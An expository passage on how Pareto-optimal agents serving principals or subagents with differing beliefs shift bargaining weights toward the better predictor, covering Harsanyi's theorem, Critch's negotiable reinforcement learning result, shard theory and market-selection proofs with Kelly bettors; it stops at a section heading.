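# How evidence shifts the bargaining weights of an agent's subagents

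## Agents with several values and several sets of beliefs

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses its actions by a rule, such as a person, a company, a robot or a piece of software. Standard models give an agent one set of values and one set of beliefs, but many agents fit that model poorly. A household robot works for a whole family, whose members may want different things from it and have different beliefs about the world. A person who wants to finish a thesis also wants to sleep. Some researchers think that a trained neural network may also contain several learned drives rather than a single goal. In each case, the agent's behavior amounts to a bargain over how much each party's wishes count. Can new evidence change the terms of that bargain, so that a party that began with a large say ends with a small one?

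The parties can be outside the agent or inside it. A principal is an outside party on whose behalf the agent acts. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) is about principals, such as a team that shares one office assistant program, a family with its robots, or several companies or nations that run a common security system. A subagent is a part of an agent that an observer can describe as having its own values and, in some models, its own beliefs. The main theorems are about principals, and applying them to subagents is justified only to the extent that a part of a mind resembles a party to a contract.

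A utility function represents a party's values by giving a number to every possible outcome, and the party's expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the outcomes are. An agent with several parties to satisfy can multiply each party's expected utility by a bargaining weight, add up the results, and choose the action with the highest total. By convention, the weights add up to one. The weights are meaningful only once the scale of each utility function is fixed, because doubling all of one party's utilities has the same effect as doubling its weight.

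A party's bargaining weight can differ from its share of outcomes, which is how much of what the agent produces goes to that party's values. Suppose an agent divides 100 acres between two parties with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If each party's utility is proportional to its acreage, the weighted total is highest when the first party gets all 100 acres. If each party's utility is the logarithm of its acreage, so that each additional acre matters less than the one before, the best division is 90 and 10. If the second party doesn't want land but wants something that takes nothing away from the first, it can get everything it wants with a weight of 0.1. A minority value, meaning one whose party starts with a small weight, may therefore do much better or much worse than the weight suggests.

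A policy specifies what the agent does after every possible history of observations and actions. Critch and Russell call a policy Pareto-optimal if no other policy raises one principal's expected utility without lowering another's. Each principal calculates its expected utility from its own beliefs, so two principals can both favor a policy for contradictory reasons.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

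A party's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before the agent has observed anything. Its likelihood is the probability that its beliefs gave to the observations that in fact occurred. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, joins the two most simply when one writes it in odds:

new odds = old odds × ratio of the likelihoods

A farmer has two weather models. The first gives an 80 percent chance of rain on any day, and the second gives 40 percent. The farmer puts the odds that the first model is right at 1 to 3, a probability of 25 percent. If it rains on the first day, the likelihoods are 0.8 and 0.4, a ratio of 2 to 1, so the odds become 2 to 3 and the first model's probability rises to 40 percent. A second rainy day raises the odds to 4 to 3, or 57 percent. If the first day is dry instead, the likelihoods are 0.2 and 0.6, so the first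 model's odds fall to 1 to 9, or 10 percent.

An observation changes the odds between two models only through the ratio of their likelihoods. A model that predicts badly still gains on one that predicts worse, and the odds stay the same if both models gave the observation the same probability. These changes multiply, so a small but steady advantage in prediction becomes overwhelming after enough days.

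### Harsanyi's theorem and the common prior

The economist John Harsanyi proved the classic result on bargains of this sort in 1955. As *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) restates it, Harsanyi assumed that each member of a society maximizes expected utility and that society as a whole does too. He also assumed that society is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. It follows that society's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions.

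If an agent's principals share a common prior, every Pareto-optimal policy for the agent maximizes the expected value of some fixed weighted sum of their utilities, which is w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ for two principals. Harsanyi assumed that the group already has a utility function. The post *A fungibility theorem* instead derives the weighted sum from Pareto optimality and the assumption that the available policies form a convex set.

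Each policy can be plotted as a point on a chart, with the first principal's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis. The agent can choose between two policies by tossing a weighted coin at the start, so every point on the straight line between two attainable points is also attainable, which makes the attainable region convex. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the upper right edge of this region. Through any point on that edge, there is a straight line that touches the region without cutting into it, and the line's slope gives the ratio of the two weights.

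Nothing in this argument requires the principals to agree about probabilities, because each axis of the chart can use its own principal's beliefs. Agreement matters at the next step. At the outset the agent is maximizing

w₁ × (U₁ as the first principal expects it) + w₂ × (U₂ as the second principal expects it).

If the two principals share all their beliefs, both expectations use the same probabilities, so the sum is the expected value of w₁U₁ + w₂U₂. The agent then behaves like one with a single utility function and a single set of beliefs. When it observes something, it updates the beliefs but not w₁ and w₂. The observation can still change what each principal receives. For example, if the agent learns that the first principal's crop will not grow on the eastern acres, it may give those acres to the second.

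Real agents satisfy such conditions only roughly, but Nascimento (2025) proved in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that the weighted sum still holds approximately. If a group's preferences violate the Pareto conditions by no more than some fixed amount, the group's utility function lies within half that amount of a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Like Harsanyi's result, this one assumes that everybody faces the same lotteries with the same known chances, so it doesn't cover cases where members disagree about the chances.

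Such disagreement is common. Gilboa and colleagues observe that everyone wants peace and prosperity, but people differ widely on how to get them. Their example is a duel between two gentlemen, either of whom may back down. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0, and losing, which is fatal, at −5. A gentleman who believes he will win with probability 0.85 expects 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 from the duel, which is more than the 0 he gets from no duel. If both are that confident, both prefer to fight.

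They cannot both be right, since their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 1.7. The duel is worth fighting only for a man whose chance of winning exceeds five in six, so if they shared the same beliefs, at least one of them would want to call it off. The winner gains 1 and the loser loses 5, so with equal weights and a shared probability, their expected utilities sum to −4 whatever that probability is. With the beliefs they actually hold, the sum is +0.20. An agent that followed Harsanyi's formula with one shared set of beliefs would therefore call off the duel, while an agent that added up each man's expectation under his own beliefs would have them fight.

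Gilboa and colleagues cite proofs by Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) and Mongin (1995) that this difficulty is general. When people have their own probabilities, no rule for combining everyone's beliefs and values into one belief and one utility function can respect every unanimous preference without making one person a dictator. Gilboa and colleagues therefore require society to follow a unanimous preference only when its members agree on the relevant probabilities. They prove that society's utility function is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its beliefs are a weighted sum of the members' beliefs. With equal weights, society would give each duellist an even chance of winning and an expected utility of −2. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that the two men's agreement is no argument for the duel, but not that the duel is wrong.

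Critch and Russell kept the stronger requirement that the policy be Pareto-optimal according to each principal's own beliefs and values. They found that when the principals' beliefs differ, their weights must change with the evidence rather than stay fixed.

### Shard theory and the bargaining table

The same formulas can describe the inside of a single mind. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat a network as a composite of subagents, each with a probability distribution over outcomes and a welfare function. For a language model, the outcomes are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). In their main case, a subagent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome, so a single distribution represents both its beliefs and its values. They base this choice on how such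 networks learn, since training raises the log-probability of the training text. The composite's utility is a weighted sum of the subagents' utilities, as in Harsanyi's work, and converting it back into probabilities gives a weighted geometric mean of their distributions.

Lee and colleagues prove that when only two outcomes are possible, two subagents with different distributions cannot form a composite that leaves one better off than it would be alone without leaving the other worse off. With three or more outcomes, there are groups in which every member gains. This shows that a coalition of subagents can make mathematical sense, but the analysis covers a single moment of choice with given weights and does not address how those weights would change over time.

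David Udell's overview *Shard Theory* describes shard theory as a research program on how the rewards given to a reinforcement learner, a system that learns by trial and reward, relate to the values it ends up with. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed the theory with human beings as the main case. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner then worked, they hold that human values are influences on decisions, formed by past rewards and activated by particular contexts. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward center responds, and the thoughts that led to that moment, such as the decision to visit the friend, become stronger in similar situations. The resulting influence is called a shard, in this case a friendship shard.

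Turner calls these influences "values". *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences* gives the example of valuing doing well at school, which means having an influence on one's decisions that, across a range of contexts, favors plans that lead to learning, good grades and the respect of classmates. On this view, a value need not be a perfect specification of anything. A liking for candy leads a person to get plenty of it by many routes, without an exact definition of candy. The Alignment Forum's reference entry, also titled *Shard Theory*, goes further and suggests that shards in large networks can be sophisticated enough for an observer to model them as "playing negotiation games with each other". Whether shards also have their own beliefs is a separate, disputed question.

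Turner finds reason for hope in this picture. Other things equal, the more values an AI has, the more likely it is that some of them align with human interests. It also seems easier to get part of an AI's motivation right than all of it.

An example with invented numbers shows the argument's appeal and its limit. Suppose each value an AI learns has a 5 percent chance of including real care for humans, independently of the others. An AI with one value then has a 5 percent chance of caring, while an AI with twenty values has a 64 percent chance of having at least one that includes care. But if the twenty values have equal bargaining weights, each has a weight of only 0.05, and the expected total weight on caring values is 5 percent for both AIs.

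Slight care for humans could help them a great deal if meeting their needs barely interferes with the agent's other values. It could also leave humans with only a small part of what the future might have held, or the care could be distorted, and a powerful AI would then act on it. Turner grants that the outcome may be quite sensitive to how the caring shards influence decisions.

The argument covers only the interests represented at one moment, but a powerful AI would go on learning and acting long afterwards. A caring value that starts with a weight of 0.05 has odds of 1 to 19 against the rest. If those odds halved ten times, they would be about 1 to 19,500. If they doubled ten times, the caring value would outweigh all the others together by 54 to 1. So the hope requires that human interests be represented at the start and that a value with a small weight keep or gain influence while the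 agent that contains it learns about the world.

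## The theorem that Pareto-optimal policies favour the better predictor

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proved that when an agent serves several principals with different beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy has to shift weight, as observations arrive, toward the utility function of whichever principal predicted them better. Critch and Russell restated the theorem under a stricter definition of Pareto optimality, and *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) added a test in a small grid world. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Critch called the theorem easy and guessed that nobody had proved it sooner because the people who study sequences of decisions and the people who study disagreement had rarely combined their subjects.

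### A bet on the color of a cake

All three papers use the same example. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each assigns a utility of 0 to getting no cake, 20 to getting half and 30 to getting all of it. The robot can give the whole cake to Alice, give it to Bob, or cut it in half. Neither cares about the cake's color, but they disagree about what it will be. Alice thinks there is a 90 percent chance of red and a 10 percent chance of green, while Bob's probabilities are the reverse. They have to choose the robot's policy before anyone sees the cake.

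If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and Bob, by his own probabilities, also expects 27. Both prefer this policy to the even split, although it is in effect a bet on the cake's colour, which neither of them cares about.

As with the duel, the gain exists only because they disagree. Whatever probability of red they agreed on, their two expectations would add up to 30 from the bet and 40 from the even split.

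A robot with fixed bargaining weights cannot carry out this bet. Suppose Alice's weight is r, Bob's is 1 − r, and the robot looks at the cake and then picks the division with the highest weighted total. Whatever the cake's color, giving Alice everything scores 30r, giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − r), and cutting the cake in half scores 20.

- If r is below 1/3, the robot gives Bob the whole cake every time, and Alice expects 0.
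- If r is between 1/3 and 2/3, it always cuts the cake in half, and each of them expects 20.
- If r is above 2/3, it gives Alice the whole cake every time, and Bob expects 0.

When Alice's weight is exactly 1/3, cutting the cake in half ties with giving it all to Bob, so the robot could use the color to break the tie. It might cut red cakes in half and give green ones to Bob, in which case Alice would expect 18 and Bob 29. Alice can expect at most 20 at this weight, which she gets if the robot always cuts the cake in half. At 2/3, the same holds with Alice and Bob swapped. Whatever fixed weight the robot uses, at least one of them expects less than 27.

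Weights that respond to the evidence do better. Alice and Bob start with 0.5 each, and the robot multiplies each weight by the probability that person gave to the color that appears. If the cake is red, the weights become 0.45 for Alice and 0.05 for Bob, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the cake then scores 27, cutting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. If the cake is green, the same calculation favors Bob.

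### The proof

The general theorem covers an agent that acts for a fixed number of steps, receives an observation at each step, and remembers everything it has observed and done. Each principal models the agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process. This model specifies the possible states of the world, the probability of each next state given the current state and the agent's action, the probability of each observation in each state, and the principal's utility for every possible sequence of states. The principals' models can differ in all of this. They must share only the possible actions and observations and the number of steps, so that a policy for one model is also a policy for the other.

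**The attainable expectations form a convex region.** As in the argument for Harsanyi's weighted sum, an initial coin toss between policies makes the region convex. With finitely many steps, actions and observations, the region is a polygon. For the cake, its upper right edge joins five policies:

| If the cake is red | If the cake is green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |
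| All to Alice | Half each | 29 | 18 |
| All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| Half each | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |

The policy of always cutting the cake in half, at 20 and 20, lies inside this edge.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that weighted sums can miss some Pareto-optimal policies if an agent may not randomize. Suppose that three options give Alice and Bob utilities of 10 and 0, 4 and 4, or 0 and 10. Without randomizing, the middle option is Pareto-optimal, because each alternative makes somebody worse off. Yet no weights select it, since with weights that sum to 1 the middle option always scores 4 and one of the extremes always scores at least 5. If the agent can toss a coin to choose between the extremes, it can give Alice and Bob 5 each in expectation, so the middle option is no longer Pareto-optimal.

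Qiu and colleagues consider objectives that share one model of how the world changes. Grand-Clément (2026) proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the attainable region is also convex when the models differ, provided the policy can depend on the whole history.

**Each Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum.** As before, the weights, w₁ for Alice and w₂ for Bob, come from a line that touches the region at the policy's point. For instance, the bet on the cake maximizes the sum for any starting weight on Alice between 2/11 and 9/11.

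The finding that no fixed weight produces the bet applies when the robot weighs its possible actions after seeing the cake. When Alice and Bob instead choose a whole policy in advance with weights of 0.5 each, the bet scores 27 and the even split scores 20. If the robot waits until it sees a red cake and then applies the same weights to its actions, giving the cake to Alice scores only 15, so the robot cuts it in half. An agent that reapplies its starting weights at each decision therefore abandons the policy that those weights selected.

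To work out what the agent should do after each observation, Critch imagines a coin that lands on Alice's side with probability w₁ and on Bob's side with probability w₂. Whichever principal's side it lands on, the world works as that principal believes and only that principal's utility counts. The agent never sees the coin, so its expected utility is the same weighted sum that a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes. A policy that is Pareto-optimal for Alice and Bob is therefore optimal for an ordinary agent that has one prior and one utility function and is unsure how the coin landed.

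By a standard principle that goes back to the mathematician Richard Bellman, an optimal policy makes the best available choice after every history that can occur, regardless of what it would have done after other histories. The agent should therefore use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the coin after each observation. The odds that the coin landed on Alice's side start at w₁ to w₂, and each observation multiplies them by the ratio of the likelihoods. If the coin is fair and the cake is red, the odds become 9 to 1.

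The agent's own actions provide no evidence about the coin. Both principals know the policy, so they agree on how likely each action is after any given history. Only the observations can favor one principal over the other.

### The rule for each step

The result is a rule that the agent must satisfy at every step. Among all the ways of choosing its next action, it picks one that maximizes

w₁ × P₁(o | a) × E₁[U₁ | h, α] + w₂ × P₂(o | a) × E₂[U₂ | h, α].

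The symbols have the following meanings:

- w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights of Alice and Bob. They are not negative, and they add up to one.
- o stands for all the observations so far, a for all the agent's past actions, and h for the two together, which make up the history.
- α is a candidate for the next move, either a single action or a set of probabilities for several actions.
- P₁(o | a) is the likelihood of Alice's beliefs, meaning the probability that they gave at the outset to the observations o if the agent were to take the actions a.
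- E₁[U₁ | h, α] is the utility that Alice would expect, by her own beliefs updated on the history, if the agent chose its next action according to α and followed its policy afterwards.
- P₂ and E₂ are the same quantities for Bob.

Since the expected utilities depend on what the agent will do later, one has to solve for the last step first and work backward.

Alice's current bargaining weight is w₁P₁ divided by w₁P₁ + w₂P₂. The ratio of the two weights therefore follows the odds form of Bayes' rule, with the starting weights as the prior. Desai and colleagues write the rule for the coin in the same way. The rule extends to any number of principals, each with a starting weight and a likelihood.

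The agent evaluates each action for Alice using Alice's beliefs and for Bob using Bob's, then weighs the two results. It never merges their beliefs. Evidence changes both what each principal expects from an action and how much that expectation counts.

The changes in weight have to accumulate, as a second cake shows. Suppose that the robot divides another cake the next day, that neither principal revises the probabilities of the colors, and that the utilities of the two days add up. If both cakes are red, the odds in Alice's favor are 81 to 1 and she gets the second cake too. If one is red and one is green, the odds are even again and the robot cuts the second cake in half. Alice and Bob each expect 0.81 × 30 + 0.18 × 20 = 27.9 from the second cake. They would each expect 27 if the robot considered only the second cake's color. After two red cakes, the robot would give Alice a third cake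 even if it were green.

When the principals share all their beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal and cancel out, so Critch and Russell recover Harsanyi's fixed weights as a special case. More generally, an observation to which both principals gave the same probability leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged, however much they disagree about other things. But an observation on which their predictions differ changes it, even if the observation has no bearing on anything either of them wants, as with the color of the cake.

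Differing beliefs also make the best policy much harder to compute. If the principals agree on how the world changes in response to the agent's actions, the weighted sum of their rewards defines a single ordinary decision problem that can be solved efficiently. Grand-Clément reports that if they disagree about this, finding the best policy is NP-hard even for two models with equal weights, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. A real agent would therefore often have to approximate the Pareto-optimal policy.

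### Zero weights

According to the theorem, every Pareto-optimal policy follows the rule for some pair of starting weights. Conversely, every policy that follows the rule is Pareto-optimal, though this claim needs a qualification when one of the weights is zero.

Suppose Bob's weight is zero and the robot has two ways to give Alice the whole cake, one of which also gives Bob a biscuit. Both score the same, so the rule permits the robot to withhold the biscuit, even though giving it is better for Bob and no worse for Alice. Withholding it is only weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for both of them. Critch used this weaker definition in the original paper, and the theorem holds under it as stated. Critch and Russell's stricter definition rules out withholding the biscuit, so the theorem as stated is too strong under that definition.

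Grand-Clément's results fix this problem. A policy that maximizes a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities is fully Pareto-optimal if all the weights are positive. When the attainable region is a polygon, or a polytope for more than two parties, every Pareto-optimal policy also maximizes some sum with all positive weights.

A weight of zero is permanent, because multiplying it by a likelihood still gives zero. A small positive weight can grow if the party predicts well, but any positive weight falls to zero if the party gives no probability to something that then happens.

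### Settling bets or discovering values

Critch offers two ways to understand the shifts, one of which is that the agent settles bets. Critch and Russell compare the agent to a friend who holds the stakes in a $100 wager on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The birth year determines what the friend does with the money, even though it doesn't affect anything either bettor will do.

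A larger bet works the same way. Alice is 90 percent sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80 percent sure that they won't. It makes sense for Alice to propose that the agent serve her values more if they appear and Bob's more if they don't. Under the theorem's rule, their appearance multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and their absence divides it by 8. A policy is not Pareto-optimal if it could still settle another bet that both principals would want to make. In the interview with Filan, Critch described an agent that settles a small bet at every time step for as long as it runs, so the weight of a principal with very inaccurate beliefs keeps falling.

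In the cake example, Alice and Bob also each expect their own bargaining weight to rise. If they start with 0.5 each, Alice thinks it 90 percent likely that her weight will rise to 0.9 and 10 percent likely that it will fall to 0.1, so her expected weight is 0.82. Bob expects the same for himself.

The word "bet" can mislead, however. The post *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* points out that the proof assumes Pareto optimality for the group, so it doesn't show that each party would choose these particular bets out of self-interest. A small change in weight often leaves the agent's choice the same, until the weight crosses a threshold and the choice changes completely. In the cake example, the division stays the same as Alice's current weight rises from 0.34 to 0.66, and a slight further rise gives her the whole cake. A selfish bettor would take such thresholds into account, but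 the theorem's rule ignores them.

Critch's other reading, "moral realism with Bayesian updating", treats the hidden coin as real. Moral realism is the view that moral questions have objectively right answers. An agent that believed in the coin would think that one outlook is correct about both how the world works and what is worth pursuing. Evidence about how the world works would therefore also make the agent more confident about which values are right. In Desai and colleagues' terms, its belief about the coin is its belief about which utility function is "correct".

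A person might have two outlooks. In the first, effort generally brings success, and achievement is what matters in life. In the second, success is mostly luck, and what matters is time with friends. If this person follows the theorem's rule and then sees hard-working colleagues do well, the first outlook gains weight because it predicted this better, and the person comes to value achievement itself more. In ordinary learning, by contrast, someone who cared only about friends might work harder after learning that effort brings success, but only to have more time with them.

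Critch calls the coin a fiction and acknowledges that many people consider mixing facts and values this way an error. Nothing about the observed colleagues shows that achievement is good. But people often report feeling that observing the world can answer moral questions. Critch suggests that if a person's mind roughly follows a Pareto-optimal policy for several outlooks, a shift of weight between them might feel like finding such an answer.

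An agent that settles bets between two parties and an agent that is unsure which of two outlooks is correct will act the same way if they have the same weights, likelihoods and utilities. An observer who saw only an agent's actions therefore could not tell whether its values had changed because one party won a bet or because the agent believed it had made a moral discovery.

### What the theorem assumes

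The agent must have full memory. Grand-Clément gives an example that amounts to a choice between two buttons. In the first model, button A gives a reward of 1 and ends the game, while button B does nothing. In the second, B gives a reward of 4 and ends the game, while A does nothing. A reward that comes one step later is worth half as much. A policy without memory that presses either button with equal probability at every step has an expected value of 2/3 in the first model and 8/3 in the second. An agent that remembers its first press can try the other button next. If it starts with B with probability 2/3 and with A otherwise, its expected value is still 2/3 in the first model but rises to 10/3 in the second.

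The principals must also agree on the whole policy before the agent observes anything, and not change it afterwards. Once the robot has seen a red cake, Bob expects nothing more from the policy and so has no further reason to like it. Critch and Russell say that the benefits of such a contract depend on the principals' willingness to uphold it after its bets have been settled. They leave for future work the case where principals keep some active control over the agent.

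The parts of a single mind do not meet to agree on a policy, so the theorem applies to them only if some other process, such as training or reflection, produces a policy that could not be better for one part without being worse for another.

The theorem also assumes that the principals have common knowledge of the policy and of each other's priors, meaning that each knows these things, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. The principals must still disagree after discussing their beliefs. If Alice learns during the negotiations that Bob expects a green cake, she may have reason to doubt that it will be red. The theorem applies to the beliefs they hold once neither wants to revise them any further.

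This condition is hard to satisfy. A theorem by the economist Robert Aumann shows that people cannot disagree if they start from a common prior and have common knowledge of each other's current beliefs. Critch answered Filan that people do not share a common prior, since they differ in their genes, cultures and education. Different priors allow disagreement to last, but Critch also doubted that people ever have full common knowledge of a disagreement. In Critch's experience, longer discussion of an apparently persistent disagreement always uncovers some confusion, miscommunication or difference in information. The theorem about Pareto-optimal policies requires common knowledge of the disagreement, so if Critch is right, people can meet its conditions only approximately.

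Reviewers for NIPS 2018, the machine learning conference that published Desai and colleagues' version, raised related objections. Two doubted that principals could state their beliefs precisely enough for the agent to use them. One also questioned the demand for Pareto optimality, arguing that people often seem to prefer a fairer policy to a Pareto-optimal one that favors somebody else.

Critch demands Pareto optimality for a practical reason. In any negotiation, each party compares the proposed plan with what it could get by walking away, and a mediator may not know how good that alternative is. If the plan could be made better for one party without making the other worse off, that party may reject a plan it would have accepted after an easy improvement. But Critch also told Filan that the theorem is a description of what Pareto optimality requires, not a recommendation, and that its consequences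 can be unfair to people who enter an agreement with mistaken beliefs.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem's largest gap is that it does not determine the starting weights. Every Pareto-optimal policy corresponds to some pair of weights, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer one pair to another. A robot that gives every cake to Alice is Pareto-optimal, as is one that gives every cake to Bob. Evidence multiplies the ratio of the weights by a factor that does not depend on their starting values, so how long a party with a small weight must wait for influence, and whether it ever gets any, depends heavily on the starting weights.

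The parties' outside options limit the choice. Suppose that Bob could get half a cake, worth 20 to him, without the robot. He would then reject the policy that gives Alice every red cake and half of every green one, because it gives him only 18. Choosing suitable weights may still not be enough. If Alice's starting weight is exactly 9/11, that policy ties with the bet on color, and so does every random mixture of the two. Only mixtures that select the bet with probability at least 2/9 give Bob the 20 he needs, but maximizing the weighted sum does not guarantee one of these, since all the mixtures score the same. Critch lists this problem, along with the more general one of targeting a particular pair of expected utilities, among six limitations of the theorem. One possible remedy is to alter the principals' utility functions very slightly, so that the region's straight edges become curves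 and each pair of weights picks out a single point.

A third limitation is that the paper leaves out information sharing, though parties can improve their beliefs, unlike their preferences, by talking to each other. If Alice knows that Bob has seen things she has not, she would be foolish to bet against him. She might instead give up some of her starting weight in return for what he knows. According to MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement of Critch's result by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Critch then worked, it is not clear how parties should make such trades in practice. Critch told Filan that the absence of information sharing was a major difference between the paper and what real institutions need.

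The theorem also takes each principal's beliefs and utilities as given. A real agent would have to learn them, and the principals might not report them honestly. A conference reviewer thought the rule discourages lying, because a principal whose model explains the observations badly loses weight. Critch was less confident, because a principal could overstate its outside option to get a larger starting weight, or report beliefs that exaggerate how much the agent's actions affect its utility.

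The last item on Critch's list is the assumption of a clear boundary between the agent and the world. That assumption fails if others can copy or simulate the agent to predict its actions, and the principals might then unknowingly give it a policy that leaves it open to extortion. In the interview, Critch connected this with another shortcoming. Bayes' rule covers changes of belief that come from observation, but people and computers also change their beliefs by thinking longer about what they already know. The theorem therefore has no way to reward a party for working something out first.

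## Proofs about which traders keep their wealth in the long run

Before Critch, economists used nearly the same mathematics to ask whether the best predictors end up with all the wealth when traders with different beliefs bet against one another for long enough. Lawrence Blume and David Easley gave the name "market selection hypothesis" to the conjecture that they do. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) surveys theorems that prove the hypothesis under some conditions and examples where it fails under others.

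The idea began as a defense of the assumption that firms maximize their profits. As Blume and Easley (2007) recount in *Market Competition and Selection*, Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that firms survive by making profits, whatever reasoning led to them. A firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners loaf. In 1953 Milton Friedman added that firms that act like profit maximizers prosper and expand while the others lose resources, so economists may as well assume that firms maximize profits. Paul Cootner applied the argument to investors in 1964, reasoning that any group that forecast prices better than average would grow richer and gain more influence over prices, which would move closer to true values.

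In an early attempt at a proof, Blume and Easley (1992) studied traders who all follow the same rule for saving. As Sandroni (2000) reports in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, they found that traders who maximize the expected logarithm of the next period's outcomes eventually own everything. If none of the traders does this, the winners need not be the best predictors.

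Kelly betting is the winning rule, and a trader with a different attitude to risk can bet as if they held different beliefs. Suppose an event has a 60 percent chance of happening and traders can bet at even odds. A Kelly bettor who knows the chance puts 60 percent of the stake on the event and 40 percent against it. A trader who also knows the chance but is half as risk-averse puts 69 percent on the event. This trader's wealth grows more slowly than that of a Kelly bettor who wrongly believes the chance is 65 percent, if the two save at the same rate.

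Sandroni let traders choose how much to save as well as how to bet. In that model, if some traders have correct beliefs and all are equally patient, then whatever their attitudes to risk, every trader who survives in the long run predicts correctly. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended the result to every Pareto-optimal division of goods in an economy whose total supply stays within fixed bounds.

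### The planner's condition

Blume and Easley's proof starts from an imaginary planner who divides the economy's supply of a single good, say grain, among the traders at every date. Each trader has a discount factor β, a number slightly below 1 that multiplies the value of grain eaten later once for each period of delay, so a patient trader has a β close to 1. As in Harsanyi's theorem, any Pareto-optimal division maximizes a weighted sum of the traders' expected utilities, each calculated from that trader's own beliefs.

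If the division is optimal, the planner cannot raise the weighted sum by taking a little grain from one trader and giving it to another. After every history h of t periods, any two traders therefore satisfy the condition

λ₁ × β₁ᵗ × p₁(h) × u₁′(c₁) = λ₂ × β₂ᵗ × p₂(h) × u₂′(c₂).

The λs are the planner's starting weights, p₁(h) is the probability the first trader assigned to the history h, and c₁ is the grain the first trader gets after h. The term u₁′(c₁) is the first trader's marginal utility, the extra utility from a little more grain, which falls as the trader gets more.

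Apart from the discount factors, each marginal utility is multiplied by a starting weight times a likelihood, which is the weight in Critch's rule. Economists had therefore proved the same updating rule for an agent that only divides goods and whose actions do not affect what it observes. Critch's theorem also covers agents that change the world and choose what to observe. In that theorem, any discounting is part of the principals' utility functions, so patience raises a principal's share of outcomes at late dates without changing its bargaining weight.

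Under certain conditions, a market produces the same division without a planner. A market is complete if traders can buy and sell a claim to grain at every date and after every possible history, such as "one bushel on day 40 if it has rained on exactly 22 days". A standard theorem of economics implies that trade in a complete market leads to a Pareto-optimal division, so the planner's condition holds there too. The traders' initial wealth determines the λs, so the starting weights, which Critch's theorem leaves open, come from what each party owned before the bargain.

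### Logarithmic utility and Bayes' rule

If utility is the logarithm of consumption, marginal utility is 1/c. With equal discount factors, the planner's condition then becomes

c₁ / c₂ = (λ₁ / λ₂) × (p₁(h) / p₂(h)).

This is the odds form of Bayes' rule, with amounts of grain in place of probabilities. Each trader's share of consumption and of wealth changes exactly as a reasoner's confidence in that trader's beliefs would.

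Suppose the farmer's two weather models are now traders. The first believes the chance of rain is 80 percent every day and starts with a quarter of the wealth. The second believes it is 40 percent and starts with three quarters. They trade two kinds of ticket, one that pays 1 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays 1 if it does not. Each trader splits its stake between the two kinds in proportion to the probabilities it assigns.

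The first trader spends 0.2 on rain tickets and the second spends 0.3. If it rains, the tickets must pay out the whole wealth of 1, so the traders hold one rain ticket in total, and its price is the 0.5 they spent. This price is also the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth, 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4. The first trader's 0.2 buys 0.4 of a ticket, so if it rains, that trader's wealth rises from 0.25 to 0.4, just as the farmer's confidence in the first model rose from 25 to 40 percent. The price of a rain ticket then rises to 0.56 before the second day, although neither trader has changed any belief.

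*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) reports a simulation in which 100 Kelly bettors start with equal wealth and fixed, random beliefs between 0 and 1 about the chance of an event. After the event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, the richest bettors were those who put the chance near two thirds. The distribution of wealth across beliefs matched the curve that Bayes' rule gives for a reasoner who began with no opinion about the chance.

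Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove a limit on how badly such a market can do. They measure a forecaster by its log loss, which adds up, over all rounds, the logarithm of 1 divided by the probability given to what happened. For every trader i with starting wealth share wᵢ,

the market's log loss ≤ trader i's log loss + ln(1/wᵢ).

The proof starts from the fact that each round multiplies a trader's wealth by the probability the trader gave to the outcome, divided by the market price. After any number of rounds, trader i's wealth is wᵢ times e raised to the market's total loss minus the trader's. No trader can own more than all the wealth, so this number is at most 1, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

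The bound assumes nothing about how the outcomes arise, so it holds even if an adversary picks them. For a trader who starts with 5 percent of the wealth, ln(1/wᵢ) is about 3, so the market's total loss never exceeds the trader's by more than 3, however long the market runs. For a trader who starts with a millionth of the wealth, the limit is 13.8. A small starting share therefore delays a good predictor's influence, but the delay grows only with the logarithm of 1/wᵢ. It can still take many rounds if the predictor's advantage in each round is slight.

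### The survival index

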